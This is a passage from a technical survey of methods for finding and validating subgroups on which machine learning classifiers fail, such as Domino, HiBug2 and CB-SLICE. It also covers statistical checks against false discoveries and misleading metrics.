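One family of methods turns each example into an embedding and looks for regions where mistakes are concentrated. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) places a round, bell-shaped weighting in the embedding space and adjusts its centre and width to maximise the weighted average loss. The weighting must cover a minimum share of the data, typically 2%, so that it can't shrink to a single badly misclassified example.

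The loss measures how wrong a prediction is but not in which direction. A Spotlight region can therefore contain both healthy patients whom a detector flags and sick patients whom it misses, although these errors probably have different causes. *The Spotlight* also acknowledges that the method can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none. The same is true of every search in this section.

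#### Domino's mixture model

Domino avoids mixing error types by modelling the labels and predictions separately. It assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices. Within a slice, the embeddings z follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the labels y and predictions ŷ each have their own frequencies. The method fits all of these by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

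where i runs over examples and j over slices. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose the model calls 90% of the images in slice A healthy, but only 30% of those in slice B. For an image that the model calls healthy, the prediction term favours slice A by a factor of 3 if γ is 1. With γ at 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the image has to lie much closer to B's centre to end up in B. A large γ produces slices with consistent errors, possibly at the cost of coherence, and a small γ does the reverse.

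Domino fits 25 slices and returns those where label and prediction frequencies differ most. If 90% of a slice's images show a collapsed lung but the model detects it in only 40%, the slice ranks high. A slice where false alarms and missed cases cancel out would rank low, but Domino makes such slices less likely by starting each one from a single type of outcome, such as missed cases.

To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the average embedding of the slice. It then picks the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the result. This requires embeddings from an image-text model such as CLIP.

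Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, they created a known failure by making a subgroup rare, giving it wrong labels or linking a class to a spurious feature. Domino identified 36% of these subgroups, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first among thousands was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

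The method missed most of the planted failures, and on spurious correlations a much simpler baseline, which only sorts examples by true and predicted class, did better than its mixture model. The baseline probably works because the collapsed lungs missed by a detector that relies on drains will mostly be those without a drain, so the list of missed cases nearly matches the slice. This list is worth checking before running anything more complicated.

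#### A failure direction for each class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use a simpler model. For each class, they compute CLIP embeddings of validation images and train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. The normal to the SVM's boundary is the failure direction. The procedure is the same as for Kim and colleagues' concept activation vector, except that the "concept" is whether the classifier makes a mistake.

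The separator's accuracy on held-out images shows how consistent the failure is. If the mistakes have nothing visible in common, no separator will predict them. When the team trained classifiers on data with increasingly strong spurious correlations, this accuracy also rose.

To describe the failure, the method compares a general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", with more specific captions c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". It computes

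ĉ = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

from their embeddings and selects the captions for which ĉ lies furthest towards the mistakes. Subtracting r removes what all images in the class have in common.

In one test, the classifier predicted age from a version of the CelebA photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images, but 89% of those the separator flagged as likely mistakes. In another test, Jain and colleagues made one subclass rare in each of the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, and the top caption named the rare subclass in 16 of them. This was easier than Domino's naming task, because the candidate captions for each class covered only its five subclasses, so random guesses would have been right for about four of the 20.

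The method's main limitation is that it finds only one direction per class. If a classifier misses both white cats on grass and black cats in the dark, the direction may be a compromise that describes neither group well.

#### Which embedding to search

Domino and the method of Jain and colleagues both search CLIP's embeddings rather than the classifier's activations. Jain and colleagues point out that a classifier may have memorised the few images of old women in its training set, so its activations on those images could be very different from its activations on new images of old women.

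Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the effect of this choice with precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked examples in a discovered slice that belong to the known failing subgroup. On photographs, CLIP's embeddings scored nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's activations. The gap was much smaller for spurious correlations, since a classifier that relies on a feature must represent it.

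CLIP, by contrast, may not represent the concepts that matter in a specialised field. For the X-rays, the team trained image-text models on scans paired with radiologists' reports. A hospital with neither such pairs nor a suitable pretrained model might do better with the classifier's own activations.

#### Making coherence part of the objective

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, argue that earlier methods encourage coherence only indirectly, through clustering. Their method connects each example to its k nearest neighbours in the embedding space and gives it a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. It then solves

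maximise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and α limits the slice to a fraction of the n examples. The first sum rewards mistakes and the second rewards choosing examples that are neighbours. Because the method needs only a loss, it also works for tasks such as object detection.

On a benchmark that Eyuboglu and colleagues had published, the average precision at 10 was:

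| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotlight** | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| **Domino** | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| **Manifold compactness** | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Yu and colleagues also point out that this kind of test counts only subgroups that the dataset's labels describe, so a method gets no credit for finding a real failure that nobody labelled. Eyuboglu and colleagues had partly addressed this problem by also testing simulated classifiers, whose errors outside the planted slice were random.

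### Tagging first and searching combinations

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, criticise methods that find a group first and describe it afterwards. Concepts overlap in CLIP's embeddings, so a cluster may not correspond to a single concept, and its description can be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". If every image is tagged before the search, each group has a clear definition.

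Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues published in 2024, is a simple version of this idea. According to *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), a captioning model describes every image in a class, and a second program extracts keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by how much better it matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. The output is a ranked list of words, such as "forest" for a class of waterbirds.

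A single keyword cannot describe a failure that needs two concepts at once, however. Suppose a classifier has to recognise cats in 400 photographs, each with one tag for the setting and one for the light. (These numbers are invented.)

| Tags | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 400 | 365 | 91% |
| **Outdoors** | 120 | 101 | 84% |
| **Dim** | 120 | 100 | 83% |
| **Indoors and bright** | 180 | 171 | 95% |
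| **Outdoors and bright** | 100 | 94 | 94% |
| **Indoors and dim** | 100 | 93 | 93% |
| **Outdoors and dim** | 20 | 7 | 35% |

The classifier handles outdoor scenes and dim light well separately, but it often fails when they occur together. Of its 19 mistakes on outdoor photographs, 13 come from the 20 taken in dim light. Looking at one tag at a time suggests only that the classifier has some trouble with each condition. Someone who responded by collecting more outdoor photographs would get mostly bright ones, which the classifier already recognises.

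HiBug2 searches for such combinations in four steps:

1. **Choose attributes.** A multimodal language model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It does so partly by comparing pairs of images, and partly by answering questions about what makes the task hard.
2. **Assign tags.** The model lists the possible tags for each attribute, such as "bright" and "dim" for lighting, and gives every image one tag per attribute.
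3. **Search combinations.** The program starts with single tags, then builds pairs, triples and so on, and drops any combination with fewer than ten images.
4. **Clean up and rank.** It removes combinations on which the classifier does better than on a simpler combination they contain, then ranks the rest by accuracy.

The third step is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten attributes with four tags each give 40 single tags, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples. But adding a tag cannot increase the number of matching images. If only eight of the dim outdoor photographs show a partly hidden cat, the program can discard that triple and every longer combination that contains it. It cannot discard combinations for having high accuracy, because accuracy can fall sharply when a tag is added, as in the table. Chen and colleagues report that their search is 510 times as fast as a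 naive one.

With so many combinations, some will show low accuracy by chance. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of getting at most seven out of ten images right. Among 1,000 combinations of ten images each, about 70 would have an accuracy of 70% or less even if the classifier's true accuracy were 90% on every combination.

The other typical failure is a missing or incorrect tag. Earlier tagging methods mostly described the main object, so HiBug2 includes explicit questions about the background and the whole image. It also looks for failures on combinations of tags that the validation set lacks, and Chen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by up to 64.6% on some of these.

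### Grouping explanations instead of inputs

The methods above all depend on the model's mistakes, so they can miss a shortcut that gives the right answer on nearly every available image. Spectral Relevance Analysis looks for different ways a model reaches the same answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* to avoid inspecting thousands of explanations by hand.

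The explanations come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels of the image. It starts with the class score and works backwards. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, then unit i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where the inner sum covers all units k that feed into j. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 1 and 2, they get 2 and 4 of it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the class score. Plotted as an image, they form a heatmap of the regions that mattered.

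Spectral Relevance Analysis takes a trained model and the images of one class, and groups the heatmaps as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image and shrink it to a small, uniform size.
2. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours. One common measure of the similarity between heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Put the similarities into a matrix S and compute the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total similarity to the others.
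4. Look for a jump in the sorted eigenvalues. Four completely separate groups would give exactly four zeros, so four small values followed by a clear jump suggest four groups.
5. Cluster the heatmaps using the eigenvectors that belong to the small eigenvalues, and show each cluster to a person.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups. One group focused on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two focused on a photographer's source tag in the corner, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this before the team started examining heatmaps. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

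The clustering also revealed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. When the team changed the padding, the network's output changed considerably.

A heatmap highlights the bird whether a classifier uses the bird's colour or shape, so these two strategies can end up in the same cluster. Computing the relevances at a deeper layer can help, because different units there may respond to colour and shape. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show two clear clusters for handwritten zeros, half of which they had coloured red.

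That case is easy because the feature is simple and the two groups are the same size. Delzer and Bender also used the clusters as group labels for repair methods that need them, on datasets where the failing groups were extremely small. They found that the analysis struggled with complex features and severe imbalance, which is a serious limitation because error slices are often rare. Someone also has to decide whether each cluster shows a legitimate strategy, because the method does not distinguish reliance on a rider from reliance on a source tag.

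### Grouping by concept errors

Domino and Bias-to-Text describe failures using CLIP, which may not represent an image the way the classifier does. CB-SLICE avoids this by searching for error slices in a concept bottleneck model, whose labels depend only on its predicted concepts. It takes the model and the validation examples it misclassified, and returns groups of mistakes with a short list of concepts for each.

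**Step 1: select the concepts most likely to cause errors.** For each misclassified example, CB-SLICE estimates how much the label prediction would change if someone intervened on concept i. The expected-change score is

Tᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ₍ᵢ₌₀₎ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ₍ᵢ₌₁₎ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the current predicted distribution over the classes, and ŷ₍ᵢ₌₀₎ and ŷ₍ᵢ₌₁₎ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent or present. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The method averages each concept's scores over the mistakes in each true class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages, ten per class in the experiments.

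In these experiments, the label predictor received each concept as a yes or no. Setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing, so only the opposite value contributes to the score. Suppose a model gives the label "waterbird" a probability of 80%, and changing "water background" from present to absent reduces this to 30%. The divergence is about 0.58. If the model gave the water background a probability of 60%, the score is 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23. If it gave 90%, the score is only 0.06. A concept that the model predicts wrongly with near certainty therefore scores close to zero even if it determines the label, which could hide a strong shortcut.

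In its second step, CB-SLICE groups the mistakes into slices. It converts the predicted probability of each selected concept into a logit, log(ĉ / (1 − ĉ)), and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to these values. Two extra terms in the loss favor slices whose examples share the same true concept values and the same predicted ones. This separates, for instance, small birds that the model mistakes for medium-sized ones from birds that are medium-sized.

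**Step 3 explains each slice.** The method intervenes on each concept again, this time measuring how much the intervention changes an example's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts with the largest average effect become the slice's keywords. The method reports each keyword with its predicted value and whether that prediction was correct.

#### How well it finds known failures

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on datasets with two known failing groups each. On Waterbirds, these were the birds on mismatched backgrounds. On CelebA, the task was to predict sex, and the failing groups were blond men and a group of women defined by their make-up. GEORGE, one of the methods compared, clusters the embeddings within each class. The table gives the average precision at 10 over five runs, for bottleneck models with sequential and joint training:

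| Method | Waterbirds, sequential | Waterbirds, joint | CelebA, sequential | CelebA, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domino** | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| **GEORGE** | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| **HiBug2** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| **CB-SLICE** | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

CB-SLICE has the highest score in every column, although its lead over Domino in the first column is small compared with the standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.03. The ten top-ranked images are also a poor guide to the rest of a slice. With joint training on Waterbirds, 76% of the images in CB-SLICE's matched slices belonged to the failing group, compared with 24% for Domino.

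Part of this advantage comes from searching only the mistakes. The two failing groups make up 5% of the Waterbirds validation images, but the reported accuracies imply that they account for about 44% of the sequential model's mistakes. Sorting those mistakes by true class would alone give an average precision of about 0.59, because about 91% of the misclassified landbirds were on water and 27% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land. CB-SLICE does clearly better than that, Domino somewhat better, and GEORGE and HiBug2 much worse.

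The comparison is probably unfair to HiBug2. Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels but had it search all classes together, because searching each class separately produced slices too small to score. In the combined search, the tag "water background" covers 155 landbirds and 775 waterbirds, so HiBug2 needs further tags that describe the bird to isolate the landbirds.

#### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

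CB-SLICE records whether each concept prediction was correct, so it can distinguish failures that involve wrong concept predictions from those that don't. In one slice of Waterbirds, for example, the model misclassified landbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labelled medium-sized in the dataset are waterbirds, so this mistake pushed the prediction towards "waterbird". The lake background also contributed, but it cannot fully explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water.

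In the other kind of failure, every concept in the explanation is correct but the label is wrong. Konforti and colleagues created an example with pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, labelled with their sum. They coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red, leaving 25 uncoloured among 3,775 training examples. On new uncoloured (1, 1) pairs, the bottleneck models recognised both ones but never gave the correct sum. The label predictor's training data contained many ones in each position, but few uncoloured pairs of ones. The team also reduced the (2, 2) pairs to 25 training examples, and the label predictor then got every (2, 2) pair wrong.

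In the first case, correcting the wrong concept value may fix the label. In the second, the concept values are already correct, so the label predictor needs more examples of the combination or a different way of combining the concepts.

CB-SLICE can find only failures that its concepts describe. For Waterbirds, the researchers added four background concepts to the 112 bird concepts, so the list already included the known cause of the failures. Someone investigating an unfamiliar failure would not know which concepts to add.

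The method also explains the mistakes of the bottleneck model, which may differ from those of an ordinary network trained for the same task. The ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds in front of land, compared with 47.7% for the sequential bottleneck model and 63.6% for the joint one. A team that has deployed the ordinary network would have to check whether it makes the same mistakes for the same reasons.

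### Asking a person during the search

Fully automatic searches have to guess which similarities matter to people. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, propose asking a person about a few carefully chosen examples instead. They illustrate the idea with a question to GPT-5 about whether London or Montreal is further north. It answered Montreal, which is wrong, perhaps because it associates cold places with the north. A search could then propose a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and ask a person whether the model makes the same mistake. (It does, since Paris is slightly further north.)

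The procedure starts with a few examples that a person has marked as inside or outside the slice. A small classifier learns to predict membership from a language model's activations. A person then labels the example with the least certain prediction, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. The resulting classifier can find more members of the slice.

The team tested this on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, using activations from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The slices were based on existing labels, such as comments that mention women or Christians and comments that readers disagreed with. A few hundred labeled comments were enough to identify comments about women or Christians accurately. For slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labeled comments. Comments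 that mention a group often share words, while comments that people disagree with can be about almost anything.

On "disagree", choosing uncertain examples to label worked better than choosing varied ones or picking at random. A small neural network that needed careful tuning reached the highest accuracy, 85.8%, with 250 of the 12,504 available labels. A linear classifier came closer to that result with features from a sparse autoencoder (83.0% with 1,000 labels) than with the raw activations (81.0% with 3,500 labels).

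These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each slice is. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always predicted "no" would score 80%. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well their method recognises a slice someone has already defined. They did not measure whether it can find an unknown slice or whether a toxicity classifier does badly on the slice. For now, the method looks most useful for expanding a few suspicious errors into a larger set.

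### Predicting failures from internal concepts

The same internal features can flag individual outputs that are likely to be wrong. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* for models that outline tumours in medical scans. They counted an outline as a failure if its overlap with the correct one fell below a threshold.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on each of six layers of the model, with 1,536 features per layer. They then trained a classifier on all the features to predict failures. On prostate scans, failed outlines activated fewer features than successful ones, and did so more weakly. The averages differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations. In one example, a feature that responded to tumours was strongly active in a successful case and almost inactive in a failed one.

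The detector also worked to some extent on a prostate dataset it had not trained on, with an AUC of 0.74. Measures based on the outlining model's own confidence had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. However, only the detector had learned from labelled failures. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the raw activations using the same labels, which would show how much the autoencoder contributes.

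The method outputs a warning about one scan and ranks the features behind the warning. To find a subgroup, someone would have to collect the flagged scans and check which features they share. Two radiologists agreed with the names given to a selection of features, such as parts of the prostate. But Ma and colleagues report that some of the most predictive features have no recognisable meaning, and that the method doesn't show whether the features that accompany failures cause them. For example, a scan with few active tumour features might contain an obvious tumour that the model overlooked, or a tumour that is small and faint.

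## Checking that a suspected subgroup and its cause are real

Suppose a search returns 40 photographs of dogs, which someone describes as "dogs behind fences". A classifier gets 8 of them wrong, an error rate of 20%, compared with 8% overall. The difference could be due to chance. The description could also be wrong, if the classifier does well on most other photographs of dogs behind fences. Even if it does badly on those too, the fences may not be the cause, since dogs behind fences may also be further from the camera.

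Each of these mistakes wastes effort. If the errors are due to chance, there is nothing to repair. A wrong description leads a team to collect the wrong photographs, and a wrong cause may lead it to remove a harmless concept. Yet Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *VibE*, interviewed seven machine learning engineers and found that they seldom tested their explanations of errors and often went straight to changing the model, the data or the metrics.

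### Is the error rate really higher?

If the true error rate on the 40 photographs is 8%, the expected number of errors is 3.2. The probability of at least 8 is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, k) · 0.08ᵏ · 0.92⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013

where the sum runs over k from 8 to 40, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of 40. For a subgroup that someone had named in advance, this would be fairly strong evidence. But a search through 1,000 subgroups of this size would turn up about 13 with 8 or more errors, even if the classifier did equally well on all of them. Overlap between the subgroups doesn't change this expected number. It does make false alarms come in clusters, so five similar slices are not five independent pieces of evidence.

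A search for high-error subgroups also exaggerates the error rates of subgroups that really are difficult, because it favours those whose measured error was raised by chance. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, point out that estimates are likely to be biased when the same data are used to define the subgroups and to measure performance on them. They therefore split the data, using one part to find subgroups and the other to measure performance.

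Another safeguard is a correction for multiple tests, which demands stronger evidence from each subgroup. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 subgroups below 5%, each p-value must be below 0.00005, which here takes 12 errors in 40. Unfortunately, this also rejects most real failures. It is usually better to draw up a shortlist of, say, 20 subgroups and test them on new images, since the correction then has to cover only 20 tests:

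| Test | Errors needed | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 8% | Chance of passing if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same 40 images, no correction** | 8 of 40 | 1.3% | 56% |
| **Same 40 images, corrected for 1,000 tests** | 12 of 40 | 0.005% | 9% |
| **100 new images, corrected for 20 tests** | 17 of 100 | 0.24% | 81% |

The last row applies only to subgroups that have already made the shortlist.

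Bonferroni limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported subgroups. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q · r / L

and reports the first r subgroups, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 1,000 subgroups and q at 10%, a p-value of 0.013 passes only if about 130 subgroups have p-values at least that small. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on clinical subgroups, recommends controlling the false discovery rate when exploring many candidates and the family-wise rate when confirming a claim. The same division of labour makes sense for error slices, with the stricter standard reserved for failures that would be expensive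 to repair.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a pattern that almost disappeared on new data. They looked for patterns in the errors of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions about long documents. Among 34 properties of the questions, the density of names and similar phrases stood out. The error rate was 36 points lower on questions with a high density (p = 0.008). After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the p-value was 0.28, and on held-out questions the difference was only 5 points.

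However, failing to confirm a gap is only weak evidence that there is none. The team had only 55 to 80 examples for discovery and about as many for confirmation. In simulations with these sample sizes, their procedure confirmed a real gap of 10 points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be about 36 to 47 points for the procedure to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

The procedure shuffles each property's labels across the examples to estimate how large a gap chance can produce. It then requires a gap of at least 10 points on held-out data. Standard permutation tests with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction and the same held-out check confirmed the same patterns, and they raised fewer false alarms in simulations with no real patterns. The held-out data therefore seem to matter more than the new method.

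### How size and class balance distort the comparison

A model can score differently on two subgroups even if it distinguishes the classes equally well in both. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malignant skin lesions and correctly clears 95% of benign ones has an accuracy of 94.7% in a subgroup where 2% of lesions are malignant, but 90.5% where 30% are. Its precision, the share of flagged lesions that are malignant, is 25% in the first subgroup and 87% in the second.

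Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found such an effect in a real skin-lesion classifier. Its accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because the subgroups had different shares of malignant lesions. The differences in AUC were not significant. They also warn against comparing subgroups by area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of positive cases, or by the usual measure of calibration error, which depends on sample size.

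Subgroups with similar AUCs can still have different error rates, and those errors affect patients. In a chest X-ray model, Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences between racial groups in specificity for the label "no finding", but not in AUC. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using a single threshold for all groups produced different error rates. Adjusting the threshold may be a better remedy for this than retraining the model.

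AUC can also be misleading when a subgroup is small. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searched tabular datasets, such as census records, for subgroups with a low AUC. In each of the five datasets in its main comparison, the five worst subgroups had on average 22 to 29 members, just above the minimum of 20, and about 95% of the members belonged to the same class. A subgroup of that size may have only one member of the rarer class, and if the model ranks that member badly, the AUC can fall to zero. Only one of the 25 subgroups was significant on separate data.

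To test each subgroup's significance, the team drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance and counted how many had an AUC at least as low. They then applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the subgroups overlap. When they changed the search to favour larger, more balanced subgroups, between 22 and 99 of the top 100 passed on each of the four larger datasets, but none passed on the smallest, which had 690 records.

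Favouring larger subgroups can also produce misleading rankings. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a search that scores each subgroup by multiplying its deviation from the average by its size. With 30 examples of an unusual subgroup, the search ranked a larger, ordinary one above it more than 20% of the time.

Common subclasses also dominate the overall score used for comparison, as treated patients did in the collapsed lung example. One remedy is to give the subclasses equal weight. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model detects 95% of a class's common subclass but only 10% of its rare one. Equal weighting lowers the measured detection rate for the class from 86.5% to 52.5%. In one collection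 of tabular benchmarks, the overall score correlated at 0.985 with the score on the largest subclass and at 0.789 with the score on the smallest.

Reweighting normally requires subclass labels for the test data. Where these are missing, Maxson and colleagues train a second classifier to estimate the probability qₛ(x) that example x belongs to subclass s, and give the example the weight

a(x) = Σₛ qₛ(x) · uₛ

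where uₛ is larger for rarer subclasses. This narrowed the gap between the two correlations from 0.196 to 0.129, while the true labels would have narrowed it to 0.047. The reweighted score was sometimes higher than the original, because some rare subclasses are easy, as metal implants were on the bone X-rays. Rarity is therefore a reason to check a subgroup but not evidence that the model fails on it.

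### Does the description fit?

A description has to fit the images in the slice and also pick out other images on which the model does badly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can write such descriptions. They trained an image network to detect objects in everyday photographs, without planting any failures. Each slice they made contained photographs with the same kind of object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. A third of the slices came from Domino, a third came from another clustering method called PlaneSpot, and a third were random samples of the network's mistakes.

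Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices, with up to 20 photographs per slice. For each slice, they described a group of photographs they thought the network did badly on and marked the photographs that matched. This produced 180 descriptions, three for each of 60 slices. To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to find similar photographs of the same object and selected up to 40 that actually matched. They counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general.

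| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Matching photographs out of 20, on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Random mistakes** | 35% | 8.8 |
| **PlaneSpot** | 49% | 12.8 |
| **Domino** | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference in correctness between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. The percentages leave out 44 descriptions for which the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs, and some of these may have described the rare subgroups that such a search is supposed to find.

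Descriptions that fitted a slice well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. The correlation between the number of matching photographs and the size of the accuracy gap was only 0.08.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for mistakes. Suppose a network misses the broccoli in 40 of 400 photographs of broccoli in white bowls, the same 10% error rate as with other broccoli photographs. A search could group 20 of those 40 into one slice. Every photograph in the slice would be a mistake that fits the description "broccoli in a white bowl", even though the network does no worse with white bowls than without them. Finding this out requires checking photographs of white bowls in general, including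 those the network got right.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones. Having a second person describe a slice is therefore worthwhile before anyone spends money based on the first person's description. The study involved 15 students and five types of object, so its percentages may not apply to other settings, such as radiologists reading X-rays. The reason coherent slices can mislead probably does still apply.

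#### Descriptions written by models

Language models can now write the descriptions, but their descriptions need the same check. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting slices, notes that they are often too general to capture the details of an error.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a check into the search. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each object meets the condition. If the condition describes a real failure, the detector's error rate should rise with this probability. The method tests for this rise only among objects with a probability above 0.5, which excludes many of the matches that the vision-language model has hallucinated.

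On the team's own benchmark of detection failures, an average of 73% of the ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. But the team had removed all errors outside the expert-defined slices, so the benchmark contains little of the random error that causes false alarms. The method also keeps a condition if the error rate rises steeply enough in any one of many small ranges of probability, which can happen by chance, so a condition that passes still needs to be tested on new images.

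The instructions for describing errors can matter more than the choice of model. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) studied language models' errors in eleven languages. It compared the judgments of a model that sorted wrong answers into categories of failure with those of other models and native speakers. Agreement on which answers were correct was high, with a kappa of 0.85 to 0.93 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but kappa for the category of failure was only 0.05 to 0.35. When the researchers gave the sorting model the same instructions as the native speakers, its agreement with a second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the cases it could classify. Half of the failures also fitted more than one category, so a single label may not have been enough.

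### Does the concept cause the errors?

Even a correct description may name something that only accompanies the cause. Yuan and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose food detector did badly on some photographs of burgers. All of these photographs also showed other dishes, including bread and sides such as fries, and it was unclear whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem.

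In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions can show whether a suspected cause is real, or reveal one that nobody had suspected. They created flawed networks by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, for example hand X-rays of children before puberty. Then they compared networks that relied on the added feature with normal ones, using three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of important pixels, TCAV scores, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

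Heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and the test image contained it. But they often highlighted the tag in normal networks too, which could lead someone to repair a flaw that did not exist. TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts specifically. When they tested only legitimate concepts, the scores of flawed and normal networks did not differ significantly. Neither heatmaps nor TCAV scores reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

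The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew which spurious features to watch for and others did not. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier:

| Explanation | Not told about the features | Told about the features |
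|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 4 |
| **Heatmap** | 3 | 3 |
| **Influential training images** | 3 | 3 |
| **TCAV** | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only those given both TCAV scores and a warning rejected the flawed classifier. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since people given influential training images gave the normal classifier a 3 as well.

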